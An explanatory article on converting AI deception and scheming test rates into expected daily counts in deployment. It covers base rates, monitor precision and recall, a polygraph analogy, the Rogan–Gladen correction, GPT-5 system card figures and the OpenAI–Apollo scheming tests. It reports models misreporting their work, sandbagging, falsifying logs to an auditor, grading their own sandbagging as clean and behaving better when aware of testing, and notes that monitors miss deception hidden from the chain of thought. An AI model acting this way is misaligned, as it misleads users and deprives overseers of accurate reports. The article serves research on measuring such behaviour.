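# From deception rates in AI tests to expected harm in deployment

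## How a rate becomes a count, and why rare events are hard to find

An AI model deceives when it misleads someone, for instance by claiming to have run a check that it skipped or by hiding a mistake from the person who set the task. Before releasing a model, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic give it a large set of prompts and have graders (usually other AI models) read the results for deception. They then publish the share of deceptive cases, called the deception rate, which is often a few percent or less. Depending on the test, a case may be a single response, a whole conversation, or an agent run, in which a model works through a task over many steps with little human help. Developers also run monitors, automated systems (usually other models) that read a model's output or reasoning and flag suspected misbehaviour.

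Deception test results are proportions, but anyone planning for the consequences needs counts: how many deceptive acts to expect in a day, how many of them a monitor will miss, how many false alarms people will have to read, and how much harm may follow.

### From a rate to a count

The basic sum is a multiplication:

expected deceptive responses = number of responses × deception rate

We assume one billion responses a day, a round figure that is easy to rescale, and call this the reference volume. At a deception rate of 0.1%, or one response in a thousand, the reference volume yields one million deceptive responses a day and 365 million a year.

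A billion a day is modest for a large service. In August 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT users were sending more than 3 billion messages a day, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). TechRound gives a lower figure from around that time, 2.5 billion prompts a day, which OpenAI also confirmed. By early December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Chinese news site DoNews as *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. If people still send as many messages each as they did in August 2025, a little over four a day per weekly user, they now send about 5 billion a day in total. The true number may be higher. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) shows that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first, although a large influx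 of new users lowers the average. A 0.1% rate on 5 billion responses would mean 5 million deceptive ones a day.

The number of deceptive responses can also change while the rate stays the same. OpenAI's Adam Fry said in November that ChatGPT had grown from one billion to 1.2 billion users in two months, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*. If the model and people's habits of use had stayed the same, deceptive responses would have risen by a fifth without any change in test scores.

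If each response were an independent draw, chance would barely change the daily count at the reference volume, which would stay within about 2,000 of one million on 95 days out of 100. Real failures cluster, because one faulty update or one popular type of request can produce the same failure thousands of times, so actual daily counts would vary more. The long-run average would still equal volume times rate.

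The size of the test creates a larger statistical uncertainty. Suppose testers run 10,000 prompts and find 10 deceptive responses. The measured rate is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. At the reference volume, that range corresponds to roughly 500,000 to 1.8 million deceptive responses a day.

### What the sum assumes

Even with a very large test, multiplying the deception rate by the volume of use is justified only if the test prompts resemble real use, the grader judges correctly, and the rate and the volume are measured in the same unit.

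Testers often choose challenging prompts, on which models tend to fail. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the resulting rates are a poor basis for forecasting totals. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model deceives on 1% of challenging prompts, that one in a thousand real prompts is challenging, and that the model deceives once in 100,000 responses to the rest. Applying the 1% rate to the whole reference volume would give 10 million deceptive responses a day. The correct figure is about 20,000, half from challenging prompts and half from ordinary ones. Testing on representative prompts, a sample of real use not selected for difficulty or risk, avoids this error.

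The mistake can also go the other way, when people use a model in ways the test left out. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia requests make up 7.8% of messages, after an increase that followed the release of a new image tool in April 2026. A text-only test would therefore not cover about 78 million responses a day at the reference volume. The paper also reports that people at work are more than twice as likely as people outside work to have ChatGPT produce something or complete a task. A model that completes tasks has more occasions to misreport what it did than one that answers questions, so a rate from last year's mix of prompts may not fit this year's. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better as a result.

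Graders also make mistakes. If a grader wrongly marks one honest response in a thousand as deceptive, a model that never deceives anyone will score 0.1%. Multiplying that rate by a billion responses a day gives a false count of a million deceptive acts a day. A grader that misses real deception makes the count too low. An analyst who knows the grader's error rates can correct for both kinds of mistake.

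The count depends on whether the rate is per response or per conversation. If 0.1% is a share of conversations and the average conversation contains five responses, the reference volume is 200 million conversations, of which 200,000 involve deception. That is a fifth of the result of applying 0.1% to responses. Converting a rate per response into a rate per conversation is harder. If 0.1% of responses are deceptive and each conversation has ten responses, the share of conversations with at least one deceptive response is between 0.1% and 1%, depending on whether the deceptive responses are concentrated in a few conversations or spread across many.

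Some usage volumes are reported in units that don't match any deception rate. OpenAI said earlier in 2026 that its service for software developers processes more than 15 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a minute, or about 21.6 trillion a day. That would be more than 21 billion responses a day at 1,000 tokens per response, or about one billion at 20,000 tokens, which is plausible for an agent working through long files.

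### Recall, false alarms and precision

The count of deceptive responses is only the first of the numbers that matter. A developer also wants to find them, and for that purpose a monitor sorts responses into flagged and unflagged. Since each response is in truth either deceptive or harmless, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Truly deceptive | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | *a* (hit) | *b* (false alarm) | *a + b* |
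| **Not flagged** | *c* (miss) | *d* (correctly left alone) | *c + d* |
| **Total** | *a + c* | *b + d* | *a + b + c + d* |

Four ratios summarise the table:

- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the true share of cases that are deceptive: (*a + c*) / (*a + b + c + d*).
- Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of deceptive cases that the monitor flags: *a* / (*a + c*).
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags: *b* / (*b + d*). Medical studies usually report specificity, which is one minus this figure.
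- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are truly deceptive: *a* / (*a + b*).

Recall and the false-positive rate each come from a single column of the table, so a researcher can measure them on any mixture of deceptive and harmless examples, such as half and half, without the mixture affecting the result. Precision comes from a row, which combines the two columns, so it changes whenever the proportion of deceptive cases changes, even if the monitor stays the same.

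To get precision in real use, start with the number of cases, *N*. The deceptive ones number *N* × prevalence, and the monitor flags a share of them equal to its recall. The harmless ones number *N* × (1 − prevalence), and the monitor flags a share equal to its false-positive rate. Divide the true flags by all flags, and *N* cancels:

precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

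This is a form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The prevalence is the probability that a response is deceptive before the monitor checks it, and the precision is that probability once the monitor has flagged it.

### The polygraph and the ten spies

The best-known worked example of the formula in the detection of deception is polygraph screening. A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the electrical properties of the skin while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the traces whether the person is lying. US government agencies have used it to screen staff for spies. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of scientists for the US National Research Council, examines the evidence for this practice, with particular attention to the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons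 laboratories.

The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, taking a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1.0 is perfect. The assumption was generous, since the committee didn't think the polygraph could reach 0.90 in the field.

A test of this kind produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a failure. With a strict cutoff, the test catches 8 of the 10 spies and also fails 1,598 loyal employees. With a lenient one, only 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The National Research Council committee set these results, and an intermediate cutoff, beside those for a second imaginary group, 10,000 criminal suspects of whom half are guilty. With precision added, its figures are:

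| Recall | Guilty suspects flagged | Innocent suspects flagged | Precision | Spies flagged | Loyal employees flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4,000 | 800 | 83% | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 170 | 94% | 5 | 340 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 19 | 98% | 2 | 39 | 4.9% |

In each row, the test has the same recall and false-positive rate for suspects and employees. At the strict cutoff, these are 80% and 16%. A suspect who fails is probably guilty, but for an employee who fails, the probability of being a spy is only 0.8 × 0.001 / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999), or about 0.005. The odds are about 200 to 1 that the employee is loyal, and the test result doesn't distinguish the 8 spies who fail from the 1,598 loyal employees who also fail.

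A test's quality is usually summarized as the percentage of people it classifies correctly, which doesn't show any of this. The lenient cutoff classifies about 99.5% of the employees correctly but misses 8 of the 10 spies. A test that passed everyone would miss all 10 and still classify about 99.9% correctly.

A better test would solve only part of the problem. The National Research Council committee calculated the number of false alarms per true hit for a range of accuracies and base rates. With recall at 80% and one spy per 1,000 people, lowering the accuracy index from 0.90 to 0.60, which is close to guessing, raises the number of false alarms per spy caught from 208 to 741, less than a fourfold increase. Keeping the index at 0.90 and raising the base rate to one in two reduces the number from 208 to 0.21, a thousandfold decrease. The committee warned that the exact values depend on a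 simplified statistical model of test scores, but it expected their orders of magnitude to hold for any realistic alternative.

The best cutoff minimises the combined harm from misses and false alarms, so it depends on how common deceivers are and how much damage a missed one does. When deceivers are common, most errors will be misses, so a strict cutoff, which flags more people, makes sense. When they are rare, nearly all errors will be false alarms, which favours a lenient cutoff. This makes the choice difficult when screening for spies, who are rare but can do great damage if missed. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on it in screening employees, though it accepted that the prospect of a test might deter some wrongdoing and prompt some admissions.

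The review's findings on how laboratory accuracy carries over to the field also bear on AI tests. The committee used 57 studies to quantify the polygraph's accuracy. All of them dealt with specific incidents, mostly mock crimes in which little depended on the outcome, and only four simulated screening. The committee judged that these studies almost certainly overstated accuracy in real investigations, and that accuracy in screening was probably lower still.

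The other concerns what counts as a hit. Among the first 2,000 people whom the Department of Energy screened, 85 showed a "significant response", and examiners cleared them after they admitted minor lapses such as leaving a secure computer on during a short absence. If the target was espionage, all 85 were false alarms (unless one of them was hiding something worse) and precision was zero. Some officials instead counted any breach of the rules as a hit, which made precision 100%. But the committee had heard many times that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed some minor breach. If so, nearly all of the other 1,915 people were misses under the broader definition, and recall was only about 4%. AI developers face the same choice when they define deception. A grader that counts every overconfident claim will produce a different rate for the same model than one that counts only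 deliberate concealment, and neither rate means much without its definition.

### Why the false-positive rate decides what a flag is worth

The formula is easier to read as odds, the ratio of true flags to false ones:

true flags : false flags = (recall / false-positive rate) × (prevalence / (1 − prevalence))

Recall cannot exceed 100%, so if a monitor already catches half of all deceptive responses, catching the rest would only double the odds that a flagged response is deceptive. In principle, a developer can keep cutting the false-positive rate, from 1% to 0.1% to 0.01%, and each of these cuts improves the odds tenfold. The following table shows this for hypothetical monitors at the reference volume and a prevalence of 0.1%, which means one million deceptive responses a day.

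| Recall | False-positive rate | Deceptive responses flagged | Deceptive responses missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 800,000 | 200,000 | 9,990,000 | 7% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000,000 | 0 | 9,990,000 | 9% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 800,000 | 200,000 | 999,000 | 44% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 800,000 | 200,000 | 99,900 | 89% |
| 40% | 0.01% | 400,000 | 600,000 | 99,900 | 80% |

Perfect recall would only raise the first monitor's precision from 7% to 9%. Reducing its false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to 89%, or to 80% if the change also halved recall. For rare behaviour, roughly half of all flags are genuine when the false-positive rate equals recall times prevalence. With 80% recall and a prevalence of 0.1%, that is a false-positive rate of 0.08%.

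The rarer the behaviour, the lower a monitor's false-positive rate needs to be. Suppose developers are looking for something that occurs once in a million responses, or 1,000 times a day at the reference volume. A monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would find 800 of those cases a day but also raise 10 million false alarms, about 12,500 for each case it found. For half of its flags to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than one in a million harmless responses.

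Recall still matters, because the number of deceptive responses that get through equals volume × prevalence × (1 − recall). The false-positive rate does not affect that number. The last monitor in the table produces flags that people can trust, but it misses 600,000 deceptive responses a day.

A monitor's false-positive rate is also easier to measure than its recall. When deception is rare, almost everything in a random sample of real traffic is harmless, so the share of traffic that the monitor flags is an upper bound on its false-positive rate, or very nearly one. Measuring recall requires deceptive examples, and a random sample contains very few. Researchers therefore have to stage them, much as the polygraph researchers staged mock crimes, and recall on staged examples may not match recall on real deception. Prevalence is even harder to estimate. The National Research Council committee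 noted that nobody ever knows the true base rate in a screening programme and that one can only put rough bounds on it. The share of responses a monitor flags is a poor estimate of prevalence. The first monitor in the table flags about 1.1% of all responses, over ten times the true prevalence.

One remedy for low prevalence is to test only a group in which prevalence is higher. The Department of Energy later narrowed its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At the strict cutoff in the committee's example, that change alone would reduce the number of loyal employees who fail from about 3,200 to 400 or fewer. A developer could narrow a monitor's coverage in the same way. Suppose that half of the million deceptive responses at the reference volume occur in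 1% of the traffic, perhaps in long agent runs. Prevalence in that 1% is 5%, and the first monitor in the table, with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, would flag 400,000 deceptive responses and 95,000 harmless ones there. Its precision would rise from 7% to 81%. However, it would miss 600,000 deceptive responses a day instead of 200,000, including 500,000 in traffic that it does not cover.

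## GPT-5: deception flagged in 2.1% of ordinary responses

In 2025 OpenAI ran a deception monitor over a large set of conversations representative of real use and reported the results in its *GPT-5 System Card*, a safety report released with the model on 7 August. The monitor searched for signs of deception in each model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. It flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, and about 2.1% of responses from a near-final version of GPT-5-thinking, the part of GPT-5 that handles harder problems.

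OpenAI has repeated these measurements on GPT-5's successors, but the 2025 figures are still a good worked example because OpenAI also published estimates of the monitor's precision (81%) and recall (84%). A reader who also had the false-positive rate could calculate how many responses were truly deceptive. OpenAI did not publish that rate, and the result depends heavily on it.

### What counted as deception

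OpenAI counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's internal reasoning or the actions the model had taken. This excludes honest factual errors, such as a wrong date given with no sign of doubt in the model's reasoning, which OpenAI measured separately. The definition covers the known faults of o3, which sometimes claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, reported unfinished tasks as complete, or made up past experiences. According to OpenAI, simple deception, such as pretending to have finished a task, is the most common kind of failure in deployment.

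OpenAI used a second classifier to sort the flagged responses into types of deception, some of which it described as relatively minor and others as more concerning. GPT-5-thinking had a lower rate than o3 in every category except one. It more often decided not to cite sources when its instructions required citations, though in many of those cases there were no relevant sources to cite. The 2.1% figure counts a missing citation the same as a false claim that a program passed its tests, so on its own it is a poor guide to harm.

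The figure also covers only part of GPT-5. A router sends most questions to a faster model that answers without a long chain of thought, so the monitor had no reasoning to check. OpenAI noted that such models may deceive in similar ways but are much harder to study. Multiplying 2.1% by all of ChatGPT's traffic would therefore not give a reliable estimate of how many responses are deceptive.

### Correcting for the monitor's mistakes

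In its launch announcement, quoted by the technology news site TechInformed, OpenAI calls the two percentages "rates of deception", but strictly they measure how often responses were flagged as deceptive.

Epidemiologists met this problem long ago, when they used screening tests to estimate how common a disease was. In the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence and gave a correction. It starts from the two sources of flags:

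flagged rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Multiplying out the last term and gathering everything that contains the true rate gives:

flagged rate − false-positive rate = true rate × (recall − false-positive rate)

Dividing both sides by the last bracket gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

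The numerator subtracts the flags that the monitor would raise even if no response were deceptive. The denominator is how much the flagged rate would rise if every response went from harmless to deceptive. If recall equals the false-positive rate, the monitor flags deceptive and harmless responses equally often, so its flags carry no information. The denominator is then zero and the formula gives no estimate.

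This correction can more than halve a measured rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In an earlier validation study, the test had a recall of 94.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.1%. The corrected prevalence is therefore (5.3 − 3.1) / (94.1 − 3.1), or 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

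For GPT-5, recall is 84% if the validation result holds in real use, and the false-positive rate is unknown. The table shows the corrected rates for both models for a range of possible values.

| Assumed false-positive rate | o3: true rate | o3: precision | GPT-5-thinking: true rate | GPT-5-thinking: precision | Fall in true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 100% | 2.5% | 100% | 2.3-fold |
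| 0.4% | 5.3% | 92% | 2.0% | 81% | 2.6-fold |
| 1% | 4.6% | 80% | 1.3% | 53% | 3.5-fold |
| 1.5% | 4.0% | 70% | 0.7% | 29% | 5.5-fold |
| 2% | 3.4% | 60% | 0.1% | 5% | 28-fold |

If the false-positive rate is 0.4%, which matches the published precision of 81% for GPT-5-thinking, the true deception rate is 2.0%. This is close to the flagged rate of 2.1% because the false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out. If the false-positive rate is 1%, the true deception rate falls to 1.3% and almost half of the flags are false alarms. The false-positive rate cannot exceed the flagged rate. Edwards and colleagues point out that a flagged rate can rule out some error rates in this way.

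The relative improvement from o3 to GPT-5 also depends on the false-positive rate. The flagged rate fell 2.3-fold, from 4.8% to 2.1%. False alarms make up a larger share of the smaller figure, so removing them from both makes the fall steeper, about 3.5-fold at a 1% false-positive rate. The fall in percentage points hardly changes, because subtracting one rate from the other cancels the false-positive rate in the numerator. This leaves 2.7 / (recall − false-positive rate), or 3.2 to 3.3 points in every row of the table. OpenAI's data are therefore fairly firm evidence of how many fewer deceptive responses GPT-5-thinking gives than o3, but much weaker evidence of how many remain.

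### Daily counts

If a reasoning model gave all one billion responses a day in the reference volume, the monitor would flag 48 million of them for o3 or 21 million for GPT-5-thinking. The next table divides those flags into hits and false alarms and adds the deceptive responses the monitor misses, all in millions a day.

| Model | Assumed false-positive rate | Truly deceptive | Flagged correctly | Missed | False alarms |
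|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.4% | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 1% | 45.8 | 38.5 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 0.4% | 20.3 | 17.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 1% | 13.3 | 11.1 | 2.1 | 9.9 |

The two GPT-5-thinking rows differ by 7 million deceptive responses a day, although the monitor flags the same 21 million in each. If deception is spread evenly, a person who receives ten responses a day from the model would get a deceptive one about every five days at the higher rate, or about every seven and a half days at the lower rate.

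Distinguishing a false-positive rate of 0.4% from one of 1% takes a large validation set. If the monitor wrongly flags 4 of 1,000 harmless responses, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 0.1% to 1.0%, which includes both rates. With 40 false positives in 10,000, the interval narrows to between 0.3% and 0.5%.

### Why 81% precision may not hold in real use

OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision and recall on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. In an August 2025 commentary, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, cites these estimates right after the flagged rates and describes the monitor as right 81% of the time when it flags something. That is true of the internal dataset, but it holds for real traffic only if deception is about as common there as in the dataset, or if a difference in the monitor's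 error rates offsets the difference in prevalence.

In every row of the first table except the top one, the monitor's precision differs between o3 and GPT-5-thinking because o3 deceives more often. If the monitor has the same recall and false-positive rate on both models, its precision cannot be 81% on both.

The published figures also constrain what the validation set can have looked like. Rearranging the definition of precision gives the false-positive rate on that set:

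false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × deceptive share / (1 − deceptive share)

With recall at 84% and precision at 81%, the monitor's false positive rate is 0.197 times the ratio of deceptive to harmless conversations in the validation set. OpenAI did not give that ratio. The table shows what different ratios would imply if the monitor had the same error rates in real use as on the validation set.

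| Deceptive share of validation set | Implied false-positive rate | GPT-5-thinking's true rate | Precision on its real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 2.3% | 91% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 81% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 51% |
| 8% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 19% |
| 50% | 19.7% | impossible | – |

A monitor with a false-positive rate of 19.7% would have flagged about a fifth of all responses, but this one flagged 2.1%. Any deceptive share above about 10% in the validation set also implies a false-positive rate too high to fit that figure. A share below 10% would be an odd choice, because even at 2%, OpenAI would have needed 5,000 conversations to include 100 deceptive ones, and 100 is not many for estimating recall. OpenAI may have built such a set or sampled it from real traffic, but more likely its harmless examples were harder to judge than ordinary conversations, so the monitor raised false alarms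 on them more often than it does in real use. In that case, neither the precision nor the false-positive rate from the validation set applies to real use, where the true precision could be higher or lower than 81%.

There is some disagreement about how far recall and the false-positive rate carry over to other data. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises doctors to treat sensitivity and specificity as inherently stable for practical purposes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, make the same assumption about AI models that grade other models' answers. In a simulation, they kept the share of correct answers in the test data at 50% and varied it from 25% to 75% in the human-labelled data used to measure the grader's errors. The Rogan–Gladen correction stayed accurate throughout. A method that carried over the probability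 that a verdict is right, as applying the 81% to real traffic would, became biased whenever the two shares differed. But the simulation fixed the grader's error rates, so it didn't test whether a real monitor's error rates stay stable.

Medical tests often have different error rates in different populations. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a test developed on hospital patients with a suspected disease typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity when doctors use it to screen the general population. Mild cases are harder to detect than severe ones, and people with no symptoms are easier to identify as disease-free than people with a similar illness. In one set of simulations, sensitivity and specificity varied by 30% as prevalence changed. An engineering study, *From Alarms to Probabilities*, gives a more extreme example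 from fault detection in industrial machines. Its reviewers had a false-positive rate of 57.9% in a blind test on the hardest recordings, while the study assumed a rate of only 5% to 10% for pools of recordings that were easy to classify. It therefore applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to each pool separately.

If the same pattern holds for OpenAI's monitor, its false-positive rate and recall are both lower in real use than on the validation set. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, reducing recall from 84% to 60% raises the estimate of GPT-5-thinking's true deception rate from 2.0% to 2.9%. If a model misleads a user and its chain of thought shows no sign of it, the monitor will probably miss it. The people who label the validation examples may miss it too, and the 84% recall covers only the deception they recognised.

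OpenAI could measure the monitor's precision in real use directly by having people check a random sample of flagged responses. A sample of 400 would give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Multiplying the measured precision by 2.1% would give the share of all responses that the monitor correctly flagged, which is about 1.7% if precision is 81% and 1.1% if it is 53%. This share is a minimum for the true rate because it excludes deceptive responses the monitor missed. Including those would still require an estimate of recall.

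### Whether the same correction fits both models

Comparing o3 with GPT-5 also assumes that the monitor makes mistakes equally often on both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail. Fiedler compared the accuracy of two small models, using other models as graders and correcting both scores with a single set of error rates. On biology questions, one such comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. The graders were poor on those questions. The correction divides by recall minus the false-positive rate, which was between 0.09 and 0.53 depending on the grader and the model, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any mismatch in error rates.

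OpenAI's monitor looks much better on this measure, at about 0.83, so GPT-5-thinking's true deception rate is unlikely to be higher than o3's. If the monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.4% on both models and a recall of 84% on o3, its recall on GPT-5-thinking would have to be only about 33% for the true rates to be equal. The size of the improvement is less certain. If the false-positive rate is 1% on o3 and 0.4% on GPT-5-thinking, the true rate fell 2.3-fold, and if those rates are swapped, it fell 4.0-fold.

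In April 2026 OpenAI updated the card with results from 13 tests of how well a monitor can infer a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. On average, GPT-5-thinking's reasoning was more informative than o3's. If that also holds for deception in ordinary conversations, the monitor missed a larger share of o3's deception than of GPT-5-thinking's, and the real improvement was larger than the correction suggests. But those tests used a different set-up, so they are only weak evidence of the direction of the error.

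### Tests that provoked deception

The card also reports tests under conditions that had led earlier models to deceive. In the coding test, an agent received a task with an obstacle it could not overcome, such as missing network access. In the browsing test, the model needed web tools that did not work. OpenAI also removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, so an honest model could only reply that the images were missing. A fourth test used AbstentionBench, a set of questions that includes many with no proper answer. Its score is the share of those questions that the model declines to answer, but the table shows the share it does not decline, so that lower is better in every row.

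| Setting | o3 | GPT-5-thinking | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an insurmountable obstacle | 47% | 17% | 2.8-fold |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 5.5-fold |
| Missing images | 87% | 9% | 9.7-fold |
| Failure to abstain on unanswerable questions | 56% | 47% | 1.2-fold |
| Ordinary use, as flagged | 4.8% | 2.1% | 2.3-fold |

GPT-5-thinking's deception rates in the first three tests are four to eight times its flagged rate in ordinary use, and o3's are ten to eighteen times. This gap is expected because only some ordinary requests contain such an obstacle. If every deceptive o3 response in ordinary use came from a broken tool, and o3 deceived 61% of the time when a tool was broken, broken tools could have affected at most about 9% of responses. Small changes in a test can also change its results substantially, as Apollo Research found in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations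 (for OpenAI’s system card)* when it varied how strongly the instructions stated the model's goal.

The differences in improvement probably have to do with training. OpenAI had trained GPT-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. These included coding tasks with obstacles, tasks with broken tools and requests with missing images, so three of the four tests closely resembled the training. GPT-5-thinking improved least on AbstentionBench, the test that least resembled the training. But similarity to the training can't be the whole explanation, because the coding rate fell much less than the missing-image rate.

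Ordinary use mixes situations like these with many others, so deception can fall sharply in a few of them but only modestly overall. If 4% of ordinary requests ran into a broken tool (an invented figure), deception in those cases would fall from 2.4% of all responses to 0.4% at the rates in the browsing test. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the true overall rates are 5.3% and 2.0%, so deception in everything else would fall only from 2.8% of all responses to 1.6%, a 1.8-fold improvement.

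An analyst who knew o3's flagged rate in ordinary use could have predicted GPT-5-thinking's by assuming the same proportional improvement as in a test. The coding test would have given 1.7%, the browsing test 0.9% and the missing-image test 0.5%, all below the 2.1% that the monitor flagged, while AbstentionBench would have given 4.0%. At the reference volume, these predictions range from 5 million to 40 million flagged responses a day, and in August 2025 the analyst could not have determined from the four test scores which one to trust. OpenAI later developed a method for forecasting such rates from past traffic instead.

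## The Apollo and OpenAI scheming tests: rates from staged situations

Scheming is the covert pursuit of a goal that a model's developers or users did not give it. In a joint study published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for this behaviour, put models into invented situations where hiding something would benefit them, and counted how often they hid it. OpenAI's o3 did so in 13% of test runs, and in 0.4% after a new kind of training. The tests consist entirely of situations that are probably rare in real use, so multiplying 0.4% by a billion responses a day, which gives 4 million covert actions, does not forecast the number in deployment.

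### What the study measured

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines covert actions as the deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information. The researchers counted these actions across 26 evaluations, which contained more than 180 environments. Each environment is a staged job with its own instructions and often files and tools. The settings ranged from software engineering and corporate work to problems from game theory.

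No model was instructed to act covertly, but each situation made covert action useful for some goal. In some environments the instructions supplied the goal, while in others the model had to infer one or already have one from training. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI lied, sabotaged useful work or sandbagged (deliberately did badly on a test).

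In one environment without a supplied goal, o3 was asked to grade a transcript of itself sandbagging and told that its developers would not release it if the sandbagging was discovered. In some runs, o3 graded honestly only because it recognized that it was being tested. In a few, it believed the developers' claim that nobody could check its reasoning and graded the transcript as showing no sandbagging.

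The researchers then trained o3 and o4-mini, a smaller model, to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting. The first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Another requires the model to refuse and raise the problem openly if it cannot comply with the rest. The training covered only secret rule-breaking, and other researchers had built the 26 evaluations to differ from the training. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of runs for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, about thirtyfold in both cases. After further training in skills such as coding, o4-mini's rate rose to 0.8%.

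The same training reduced deception much less on an internal OpenAI test that used conversations representative of real chats. These include prompts that might lead a model to deceive, for example by claiming to have improved a user's code when it had not. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, or 2.2-fold, whereas a thirtyfold fall would have left about 1%. OpenAI cautions that the two results come from different methods and does not fully know why the second improvement was smaller. Even the relative improvement in staged tests may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

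### One scenario, step by step

In a test called log falsification, the model works for an organisation that regulators could shut down. Its instructions give it a goal, and it has tools for taking measurements and reporting them to an auditor. One measurement exceeds the permitted limit. The model can report the true value or invent a lower one to protect the organisation. If it invents one, it can later admit this during the audit or repeat the false value.

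Apollo Research ran this test on GPT-5 with two wordings of the goal. When the instructions only stated the goal, GPT-5 reported a false value in 3.4% of runs. When they added that nothing else mattered, it did so in 21% of runs, and in 18% it also stood by the false value in the audit. GPT-5 typically reasoned that the goal overrode its usual policy of honesty when given the stronger wording, but tended to produce elaborate excuses when given the weaker one. In one run it invented a backup refrigerator and a temperature for it.

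The older o3 gave false values in 0% and 1% of runs in this test, but its average rate of covert action across 24 environments was 5.12%, about twice GPT-5's 2.46%. Which model looks more deceptive therefore depends on how much weight each environment is given.

### Why 0.4% of a billion is not a forecast

Real use also gives each situation a weight, namely how often it comes up. The rate of deception in deployment is a sum over situations:

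deployment rate = sum over situations of (share of responses in the situation × deception rate in the situation)

An average over test environments has the same form but different weights. Each of the 24 environments counts for one twenty-fourth of Apollo's average, however common that kind of situation is in real life.

The tests estimate only the second factor. Suppose that one response in 100,000 (an invented figure) comes from a situation like the staged ones. At the reference volume, that is 10,000 responses a day, and a model that acts covertly in 0.4% of them would do so 40 times a day. The count would be 4 million a day only if every response came from such a situation.

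| Share of responses in such situations | Number a day | Covert actions a day at 0.4% | Covert actions a day at 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 130,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 40 | 1,300 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 0.4 | 13 |

The training changes the count about thirtyfold, while the count varies ten-thousandfold across the plausible range for the share. These counts also rest on the assumption that each response is a complete test run. If an agent needs 20 responses to finish a job, 10,000 responses amount to 500 runs, and at a rate of 0.4%, two of those runs would contain a covert action.

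Developers seldom measure what share of real use resembles the test situations. OpenAI judges that models in current use rarely get the chance to do serious harm by scheming, but expects this to change as models take on longer and more complex tasks with real consequences. If such situations became ten times as common in deployment, the number of covert actions would rise tenfold with no change in test scores.

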